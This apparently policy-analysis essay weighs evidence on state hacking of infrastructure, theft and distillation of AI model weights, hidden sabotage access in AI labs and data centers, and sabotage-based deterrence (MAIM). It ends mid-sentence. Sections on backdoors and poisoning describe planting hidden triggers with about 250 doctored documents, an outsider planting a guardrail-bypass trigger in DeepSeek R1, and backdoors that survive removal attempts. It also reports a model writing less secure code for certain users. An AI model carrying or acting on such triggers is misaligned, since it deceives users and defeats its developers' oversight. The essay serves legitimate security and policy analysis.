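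American military doctrine treats pre-positioning as ordinary work. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its law of war manual, lists "implanting cyber access tools or malicious code" as an example of how forces prepare for a main assault, and mentions gathering foreign intelligence separately. The Pentagon drew the same distinction that US officials now apply to the Typhoons, without suggesting that either activity was inherently unlawful. Doctrine doesn't show what American hackers did, and the evidence for that varies a great deal.

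The best-documented case is the NSA's operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. The NSA wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese army, and hoped to exploit the company's equipment in other countries for surveillance and, if the president ordered it, for cyberattacks. The operation was mainly espionage, but the NSA planned for both uses of the same access. The evidence is strong because the documents were the agency's own, although they do not show that it used Huawei equipment to disrupt a network.

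Nitro Zeus was more clearly preparation for sabotage. The New York Times reported in February 2016 that it was a plan to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed. American personnel had placed implants in Iranian networks to prepare for it, and the government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. The account comes from interviews with people involved, conducted by the newspaper and for the documentary *Zero Days*, and the government hasn't confirmed it.

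In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow. Its sources were current and former officials, mostly unnamed. President Trump called the story untrue and also "a virtual act of treason," though an invented story would not have revealed a secret. The newspaper said that national security officials had not objected to publishing the details. They may have wanted Russia to read them, in which case they also had a motive to exaggerate. The Chinese officials who spoke in Geneva may have had the same motive.

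Other claims about American operations have weaker support. In the film *Snowden* (2016), the main character describes American malware in Japan's power grid. Chung took his question from that scene and thought that the United States had "probably" or even "certainly" done this. A dramatized scene is poor evidence, and some of his support comes from a security expert who assumed that the United States does what China does. *The Strategist* writes that Washington works to compromise systems in China similar to those that Salt Typhoon entered, but cites no specific operation.

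In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security made a more detailed accusation, saying that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. It said the hackers began stealing data from employees' phones in 2022, used stolen credentials to enter the center's computers in 2023, and later deployed 42 specialized tools and tried to reach a high-precision timing system. The ministry warned that an attack on timekeeping could disrupt communications, finance, power and transport.

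The public evidence for this came from Chinese authorities, who have an interest in answering American accusations, and the United States hasn't confirmed it. In their account, as in CISA's description of the water utility, the hackers took credentials, moved toward a system that many services depend on and broke nothing. Chinese officials inferred preparation for sabotage from this, much as American officials did with Volt Typhoon. But an intelligence service might also want to know how China times its satellites and rocket launches, so espionage explains this intrusion at least as well as it would explain one at a utility.

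### The charge of double standards

If even some of these reports are accurate, the United States has done what it accuses Volt Typhoon of doing. Defenders of the American position can reply that preparing to disable a rival's air defenses is preparation to fight its armed forces, while hacking a town's water system endangers civilians.

The reply has support in the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects. But Nitro Zeus reportedly covered Iran's power grid as well as its air defenses, and the 2019 report was about Russia's grid. Civilians depend on both grids. An American planner could answer that power stations also supply radars and bases, and that the law allows an attack on a station that makes an effective contribution to military action if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. A Chinese planner could make the same argument about a power plant or port on Guam,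 but neither planner could easily make it about Littleton.

The distinction between infrastructure that civilians depend on and military targets is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't separate China's conduct from that of the United States. By this standard, some of Volt Typhoon's intrusions are wrong, and perhaps some American ones are too. The distinction is also hard to apply in peacetime, because the law of war requires judging particular attacks, and no one can tell from a foothold in a grid which substations an attacker would switch off.

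States customarily tolerate espionage, though many now call it unlawful when it is done by hacking. They have also agreed, without binding themselves, not to damage each other's critical infrastructure. Gaining access to that infrastructure in peacetime without damaging it falls between the two. The US objection to such access is mostly a policy preference, and reported American operations suggest that Washington has applied it selectively. Any such hypocrisy weakens the claim that China has broken an accepted rule, but it doesn't make Volt Typhoon less dangerous to the people whose water supply it could disrupt.

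Vish's proposed red line would turn the preference into a clearer standard, but she doesn't discuss what it would require of American hackers. China would have little reason to accept the limit if it applied only to Chinese hackers. To apply it evenly, the United States would have to give up access to Chinese and Russian utilities that have no intelligence value. It would also have to persuade Beijing that it had done so, although neither government could inspect the other's hidden footholds.

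## Copying model weights as a form of espionage

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training to make the model perform well. They hold most of what the training produced. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes. A hacker who breaks into a developer's network and copies that file commits espionage in the same sense as Salt Typhoon's hackers did.

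### What the thief gets and still lacks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished model without needing the research team, the months of work or the money to train it. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND on how to protect weights cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

A thief who holds the weights can also run the model in private and retrain it. A paying customer's requests, by contrast, run on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can log them, refuse them or close the account. Banerjee's informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that retraining could remove the model's refusals to help with weapons or mass surveillance.

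Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things that a thief would need, which are computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights fit together, and the thief might work it out from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than $5,000 per billion. (A token is a piece of a word, and four tokens make about three words.)

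That makes stolen weights sound easier to use than they are, because the price assumes someone already has the chips. The chips must hold the whole model in fast memory. If the model is a terabyte and each chip holds 100 gigabytes, one working copy needs at least ten chips, plus software to divide the work among them. An intelligence service could manage that, but a company with millions of customers would need far more chips. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing because of US export controls. A stolen model would therefore be more useful to China for a few demanding tasks than as a mass-market product.

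A thief who copies the weights also doesn't learn from them how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, treats the techniques behind AI progress as a separate asset. A thief can infer some of them from the weights, but others exist only in code, documents and researchers' heads. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a single sentence, which an employee can take to a new job without copying any files. But Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the techniques too.

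### How long copying takes

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, also called parameters, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a speed that many home connections reach, the transfer takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At a tenth of that speed it takes about nine days. The times grow in proportion to the size of the file:

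| Transfer speed | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 15 months |

A slower transfer is easier to hide in a busy network's traffic. Salt Typhoon operated for roughly five years without a public alarm, which would be enough time for even the slowest transfer in the table.

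A developer that can't keep every intruder out can still try to make copying too slow to be worthwhile. To stretch the theft of a terabyte over a year, it would have to limit outgoing data to about 250 kilobits per second. RAND recommends hardware that enforces such limits, but the experts it consulted disagreed sharply. Some thought limits would work well without getting in anyone's way, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate use. One reason may be that the effect of a limit depends on how many people use the system. At 250 kilobits per second, a system can send out roughly 5,000 words of English a second, which is plenty for a research team but probably too little for a service with millions of users. If the developer instead gives each of many servers its own limit, an intruder might split the file among them and copy it faster.

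A thief who has finished copying a model's weights can leave. The original file is unchanged and customers can still use the model, so, as SecurityWeek observed, the owner may never find out. Volt Typhoon's hackers, by contrast, need to keep their access because they can do little sabotage without it. A weight thief who also wants next year's model has a reason to keep access too, so a campaign to steal weights may continue indefinitely.

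### Weights compared with phone records

Salt Typhoon's main victims were the phone companies' customers, whose calls and movements the stolen records describe. Model weights belong to the developer and don't document any particular person's life. After a theft, the developer still has its model but is no longer the only one that has it.

A stolen model can also do work for a spy, whereas phone records only help the spy learn about people. Andrew Lohn, who leads CSET's research on AI and cybersecurity, said in written testimony to a congressional commission on China in April 2026 that leading models were starting to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). CNAS warns that more capable Chinese models would help groups such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon break in faster and hide better. Espionage against an AI company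 could thus produce a tool for further espionage or for sabotage. Lohn called the danger that AI would greatly strengthen China's hackers still "more hypothetical than realized", though a Chinese attacker had already used Anthropic's models to run a series of attacks with ordinary hacking tools.

The two kinds of data also lose value differently. A record of a senator's location is out of date within hours, but a map of the senator's contacts can be useful for years. A stolen model continues to work as well as it did on the day of the theft, but its lead over other models shrinks. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to trail the leading American ones by about half a year. If that gap holds, a stolen frontier model would stay ahead of China's own models for about six months.

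Reproducing the model also becomes cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years. The danger may outlast the commercial advantage, though. If a stolen model can find a flaw in a utility's software, it remains dangerous to that utility until someone fixes the flaw.

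Finally, the stolen phone records are obviously useful to China's intelligence services but hardly useful to Chinese industry, while model weights are useful to both. This matters because the United States and China once tried to separate spying for intelligence from spying for commercial gain.

### The Obama-Xi pledge

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain. Lohn recalls the hope that China would stop stealing corporate secrets to help its industries and hack only targets that Americans considered legitimate. The pledge did not prohibit ordinary spying between governments. Stealing a solar panel design for a Chinese manufacturer would break the pledge, but stealing a radar's design so that the Chinese air force could evade it would not, even if a private company had designed the radar.

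Lohn says it was unclear whether the pledge covered China's theft of US personnel records, the theft of credit data on about half of all Americans from Equifax, or Volt Typhoon's intrusions. By 2017 Chinese hacking had increased again, and he now hears less optimism that China will restrain itself.

A frontier model is harder to classify than a solar panel or a radar because the same file can serve intelligence or commercial purposes. If China's Ministry of State Security copied a model and used it only to look for flaws in foreign software, the theft would resemble the spying that the pledge tolerated. If the ministry gave the file to a Chinese AI company to sell, China would have broken the pledge. The ministry could also do both, and it wouldn't have to decide in advance, so an investigator who watched the whole theft might still not know whether it broke the pledge.

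Events after the theft are better evidence, but they mostly reveal commercial use. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a rival then offered the stolen model to the public, the developer could type the phrase and recognize its model. An intelligence service would avoid this test by running the model on its own computers, and a company could avoid it by using the stolen model privately to produce training data for its own model.

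The military value of these models makes their loss more alarming, but it weakens the complaint that China has broken its 2015 pledge on commercial theft. Just Security argues that the United States should act against Chinese companies that extract American models' capabilities, partly because they undermine the economics of US AI leadership. It gives more weight to the risk that the capabilities will reach China's military and intelligence services. The 2015 pledge did not cover theft carried out mainly for military or intelligence purposes.

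### How well developers can protect weights

RAND described 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a developer's weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees and armed break-ins. It also sorted attackers into five categories by resources and defined a security level that should stop each one.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the defenses |
|---|---|---|
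| **SL1** | Amateurs | Multifactor sign-in and standard commercial security products |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storage on servers only, with a watch on every copy |
| **SL3** | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
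| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, except in production use; eight layers |

The top category covers operations on the scale of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible." It thought the missing defenses might take about five years to develop and would probably require help from national security agencies. The main obstacle is commercial, because weights are safest on a network with no outside connections, but customers expect to reach the model over the internet.

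These levels are based on expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attacks by states. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the top levels, some thought SL3's defenses would already keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer.

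A state will also use an easy method when one is available. Volt Typhoon's hackers got far into their targets' networks with stolen passwords, so a fairly ordinary operation might be enough to steal a developer's model weights if it leaves a spare copy unguarded.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies' security has improved since 2024. CNAS says they have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that doesn't show whether they could stop a state from stealing them. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold was much harsher in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese, a comparison he took from a report by the company Gladstone AI, and argued that rival intelligence services already treat the labs as strategic targets while Washington still treats them as ordinary businesses.

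Lohn describes the cybersecurity requirements in California's and New York's AI laws as generic. He suggests that CISA could order AI companies to protect their systems or at least report breaches, as another federal agency has done for pipelines and railways. CISA's layoffs would make that harder.

### What thieves are known to have taken

No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. In April 2026 Toner gave senators three examples of AI-related theft, none involving model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, copied large amounts of confidential material while working at Google, much of it about the company's AI chips, and was convicted in January 2026. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes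 of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. By the arithmetic above, some frontier models are no larger than that, so thieves have already taken enough data from an AI company to match the size of a frontier model.

Weights have leaked without any known state involvement. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time was permanently leaked. It cites leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

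Arnold relays Gladstone's judgment that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important AI secrets, including weights. That may be true, but it is an inference from what Chinese spies can do, and he names no stolen model. The lack of a confirmed case isn't strong evidence against it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew about had never become public, and a company that discovered such a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Still, if a Chinese company were openly selling a stolen American model, someone would probably have recognized it by now, so the lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against open sale than against secret use.

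### China's mixed motives

China doesn't have an overwhelming reason to steal every leading model. Lohn thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI whatever it costs, while China is trying to get as many people as possible to use its AI. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, which takes customers from American companies. China also blocks American AI services and, as of April 2026, had reportedly not bought the American chips that the US government had recently cleared for sale to it, although smugglers were bringing in other American chips.

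Distrust may be another reason for restraint. Chinese officials worry that foreign models reflect their makers' political views, or that a developer could hide a trigger in a model to change its behavior later. A stolen model could contain such a trigger, so a cautious government might hesitate to use one for anything important.

Lohn nevertheless thought the motives for theft were growing. Anthropic had not made Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, generally available, so a government that wanted to know what it could do might have to steal it. AI companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which a hacker could use immediately, without running a model. Because these motives concern hacking more than commerce, a theft of Mythos would be easier to explain as national security espionage than a theft of an ordinary chatbot.

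### Distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way for Chinese companies to benefit from American models than copying their weights. A developer sends one model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The disputed cases involve Chinese companies that used false accounts and intermediaries to question American models, although the American companies' terms forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

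Distillation doesn't copy the original weights. The new model has its own, and its developer still has to do the rest of the training. Toner says distillation cannot steal a model "wholesale," though it can help a developer speed up or skip parts of the work. Distillation also requires repeated access. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Stealing weights requires only one successful break-in, but that is much harder than opening an account.

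In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. One outside researcher estimated that this came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be about 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens used in one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model, though not "orders of magnitude" more, as CNAS says.

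The US government has responded more visibly to distillation than to the risk of weight theft. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible for distillation. In a memorandum the next day, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A bill with the same name was before the Senate that month. Lohn doubted that it was strong enough to deter model theft, but thought it might help make distillation explicitly illegal. It is uncertain whether distillation violates existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

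The NSA, CISA and the FBI followed on September 8 (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). Their joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said all six had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." The notice doesn't show that China's government broke the 2015 pledge, because it alleges only that the government likely knew of the campaigns, not that it directed them, and because questioning a model through an account is different from breaking into a network.

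The public evidence doesn't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. Toner had testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason for China's progress. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, explains that measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

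One detail in the notice also doesn't fit its timeline. The notice lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The agencies were concerned that distillation saves Chinese companies money and time. They also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its hackers, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

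The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts and usage patterns, share what they find, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic seems to have tried something similar already. Lohn mentions that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

These measures would do little to stop a hacker with an administrator's password from copying the weights. Toner warned that focusing too narrowly on distillation could distract from such threats. She preferred steps that help against several of these threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

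## Hidden access kept in AI labs and data centers

Besides copying model weights, an intruder who stays inside an AI company might, depending on their access, follow its research, alter its next model or shut down the data center where that model runs. No AI developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state keeps such access for later sabotage. The evidence consists of a few second-hand accounts, some experiments and past hacks of other industries.

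### Four kinds of access

| What the access permits | Possible effect | When it would show | Whether the victim could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading a lab's research** | A rival learns the lab's methods and plans, while the lab's own work continues | Perhaps never | The lab can remove the intruder but can't take back what the intruder learned |
| **Altering training data or code** | A weaker or flawed model, and lost time | At once if files disappear, but weeks or months later if the change is subtle | Usually, by returning to a clean copy and repeating the work done since |
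| **Planting a hidden trigger in a model** | The model behaves normally until it meets a particular input | When someone uses the trigger, possibly long after release | With difficulty, because the lab first has to find the trigger, and customers may already have copies |
| **Disrupting a data center's power or cooling** | Training and customer service stop | Within minutes | Within hours or days if nothing breaks, but over months if large equipment needs replacing |

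Reading a lab's research can also help prepare for sabotage, because a state that wants to slow a rival's most important project has to know which project that is and where it runs. A lab can let most employees read files but not change them, but an intruder with an administrator's password can usually do both.

Training a large model takes weeks or months and often goes wrong for innocent reasons, so a subtle change to the data or code could pass for a failed experiment. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. If someone alters the data on day 30 of training and the developer finds out on day 80, the developer loses 50 days of computing if it has a clean checkpoint from day 30, and all 80 days if it has no clean checkpoint.

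*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, warns that Chinese hackers could also delete the checkpoints. The developer would notice that immediately, and backups would limit the damage. The brief presents such sabotage as something China might eventually attempt and cites no case in which it has.

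A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a response trained into a model that a particular input sets off. Developers could use one to recognize a stolen copy of their model, but an intruder could use one as an implant. Changing passwords can shut Volt Typhoon's hackers out of a utility, but it doesn't remove a trigger from a lab's model, because the trigger is part of the weights and is copied with them. The person who planted it may never have entered the lab, since developers train their models on text from the open internet.

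Of these, disrupting a data center's power or cooling is closest to what US officials fear from Volt Typhoon. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data center that loses its cooling soon has to shut down even if it still has power. If nothing breaks, the operator can restart the machines and resume training from the last checkpoint.

### Power, water and telecom links

Public accounts of Volt Typhoon name no AI developer among its victims. But the hackers entered electricity, water and communications companies, and data centers depend on all three. If a utility like the one in CISA's 2024 advisory served a data center, hackers who reached the utility's controls could threaten the data center without breaking into an AI company's network.

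The main threat would be interruption. Many data centers have batteries and generators, so a short blackout might only pause or slow training. Losing the water supply matters most where the cooling system uses up water, and even there the effects may take hours to appear. If the telecom links failed, customers could not reach the model and training spread over several sites would stall, but training inside a single site could continue.

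An AI company also has little control over how well its suppliers protect themselves. A lab could reach RAND's highest security level and still depend on a water company with weak passwords. It could buy backup equipment, but it would need enough to last through any disruption the hackers could cause at the utility.

None of this shows that Volt Typhoon's hackers had AI in mind. Some of their footholds date from years before AI data centers became a major strategic concern, and Guam's bases and ports better explain why they targeted it. But a government that has since come to care more about AI could disrupt it using access first gained for other reasons.

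### What Gladstone reported

*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article by Perrigo in Time, describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. The firm's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, spent a year on the research. They visited one data center run by a leading American technology company, together with former special forces soldiers who specialize in cyberespionage. They also interviewed national security officials, data center operators and former employees of AI labs.

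The brothers heard of two attacks. In one, an attacker stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data center. In the other, an attacker targeted a particular component of a similar data center, which would have put the whole facility out of action for months if the attack had worked. The second attack would be more serious than anything publicly known about Volt Typhoon, because the attacker tried to cause damage in peacetime instead of only preparing to. But Perrigo doesn't name the companies or the attackers, give dates, or say whether the attackers already had hidden access. The two stories are useful leads, but neither establishes that China has a foothold in an American AI data center.

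Gladstone also says that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The public version of its report reasonably omits the method, so outsiders can't check the claim. They also can't tell whether the $20,000 includes finding a vulnerable site and getting access to it.

Repairs could take a long time because many critical components come mostly or entirely from China, and some have waiting lists of several years. Gladstone expects China to delay replacements if it thinks the United States is close to a decisive advance in AI. A data center could therefore stay closed for months while the operator waited for a part such as a transformer, even after every hacker had been removed.

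Gladstone also interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that would have let attackers steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, but it remained unaddressed for months. OpenAI told Time that the claims were unclear and "appear outdated." Both accounts could be accurate, since Gladstone reported that security at the leading labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still inadequate against states.

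One site visit and a set of interviews can't support the word "every" in Time's headline. RAND's judgment that no lab could yet stop the most capable states makes the general conclusion plausible, but it doesn't show that each data center has a fatal weakness that is cheap to exploit.

### Data centers in wartime

News reports during the 2026 war with Iran described attacks on data centers in the Gulf. If those reports are accurate, a state at war has already treated commercial data centers as targets. A government willing to bomb a data center in a war would probably also be willing to use hidden access to shut one down remotely. The reports are not evidence that any government has such access, because an attack with missiles or drones doesn't require access to the network.

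That willingness may not extend to peacetime. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney writes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, whereas physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice. He thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the US and China were already fighting over Taiwan. This matches the US view that Volt Typhoon is preparation for wartime.

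### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence on hidden triggers comes from an experiment published in 2025 by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents doctored to make the models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 did not work reliably.

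The number is surprising because larger models train on more data. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, poisoning a large model would require far more documents than poisoning a small one. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of roughly 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

Mahmood gives the poisoned share of the training data as "less than 5%," which is true but suggests a share thousands of times larger than the actual one. He also concludes that a few hundred documents could probably poison even the largest models. The largest model in the experiment was about 22 times the size of the smallest, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 77 times the size of the largest. His conclusion is therefore an extrapolation, though it is reasonable to worry about the possibility.

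The trigger also had a very simple effect, making the model produce gibberish, which users would notice immediately. A saboteur would more likely want a model that writes slightly insecure software for certain customers and works normally for everyone else, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach that. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a developer's filters. The effect would also have to survive the further training that developers give a model before release.

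In another case, Mahmood reports that in 2025 a Western researcher with no access to DeepSeek's systems planted a trigger in its publicly available R1 model by posting text on the open internet. The trigger let him get around the model's safety guardrails. This is better evidence that an outsider can reach a commercial model's training data, but the effect was again limited, since people often get around guardrails without a trigger.

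Finding a trigger doesn't reveal who put it there, or whether anyone did. Lohn cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. That looks like a trigger, but it could be an unintended result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A lab that found similar behavior in its own model would find it just as hard to tell sabotage from accident.

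Removing a trigger is hard too. Mahmood cites a 2024 study in which attempts to train backdoors out of a model sometimes hid them better. He also imagines models with "secret loyalties" that work for China while the Pentagon relies on them for planning and targeting. He says researchers theorize about this, but then writes that the available evidence suggests such campaigns will succeed. The evidence shows that people can easily plant simple triggers, but not that anyone can plant a lasting loyalty or that China has tried.

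### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the ability to sabotage a rival's AI could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect countries to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a country that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others.

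The proposal describes a series of increasingly serious steps. A state starts with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It can then move on to covert sabotage, such as degrading a model during training, followed by open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. A diagram in the paper puts theft of model weights under covert sabotage, although by most definitions it is espionage. The placement makes sense if a state fears the gap between its own AI and its rival's, because copying the rival's model narrows that gap, as damaging it would.

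Access for sabotage is supposed to stabilize the rivalry by making an all-out race pointless. If China could disable any American project that came close to superintelligence, the United States would gain little from rushing, and vice versa. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also suggest, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, a government frightened by a rival's progress has less reason to bomb a data center if it already has hidden access to it.

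The idea of attacking data centers to prevent dangerous AI is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 op-ed in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium, backed by a willingness to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas a basic form of MAIM needs no treaty.

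Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already part of a military cyber command's job, even when little is at stake. Reported American operations against Huawei and Iran are consistent with this. But Hendrycks and Khoja give no example of such preparation inside an AI data center, so their argument is a reason to expect hidden access there, not evidence that it exists.

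### Problems with relying on hidden access

MAIM requires each side to know how far the other's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers, which are relatively easy to count, may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers because its developers had relied heavily on better methods. A government could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. Spying could also raise tension, since the access that lets a state monitor a rival's research also lets it steal that research.

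Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people, could serve as a red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

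Their second answer is that vague threats can work too. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. Volt Typhoon makes this example less reassuring, because its hackers got into utilities despite American threats and may only be waiting for a war before they attack.

Neither side could easily verify the other's ability to sabotage it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but access to a rival's systems has to stay hidden. A software update may also remove that access by accident. Even if the intruder checks that a password still works, it may not know whether the planned disruption would succeed. A state could therefore wrongly believe that it had a reliable way to stop its rival and discover the mistake during a crisis.

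Defenders may also find the access and close it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a standoff based on sabotage only works if labs are secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest security level. Yet given how much RAND's experts disagreed about the higher levels, nobody knows how to aim for security that only governments can breach. A lab that left itself open to Chinese sabotage would also be open to theft of its weights.

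Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening is slow and expensive, and that the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily. They add that a country which hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate would reveal aggressive intentions. That seems a poor test of intentions, because companies also want to keep thieves out, and a rival would see much the same locks and isolated networks in either case.

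Secrecy also makes it hard to use hidden access as a threat. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Lindsay and Gartzke observe that a state can advertise its nuclear weapons without making them less dangerous, whereas a state that reveals how it could hack a rival helps the rival fix the weakness. They conclude that cyberattacks are better used than threatened, and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on threats.

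An article in War on the Rocks proposes a way around this. A state could privately reveal one weakness that its rival didn't know about, to suggest that it had others at least as damaging. This might work once or twice, but the rival would then search its systems thoroughly and might find the others. A state with only one useful weakness could also bluff by doing the same.

Hidden triggers could be an exception. Delaney notes that China could insert a backdoor during the training of an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting the model with sensitive work. A utility can replace a compromised machine, but a developer cannot reliably prove that its model has no trigger, so even a false claim could do some damage. It would do less to stop a company from selling the model for everyday office work, where customers might accept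 the risk.

Even a believable threat might lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might then decide that attacking an American AI project is more dangerous than letting it continue.

Delaney puts rough numbers on the whole chain of events. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. Given both, he puts the chance that the United States would back down at another 60 percent:

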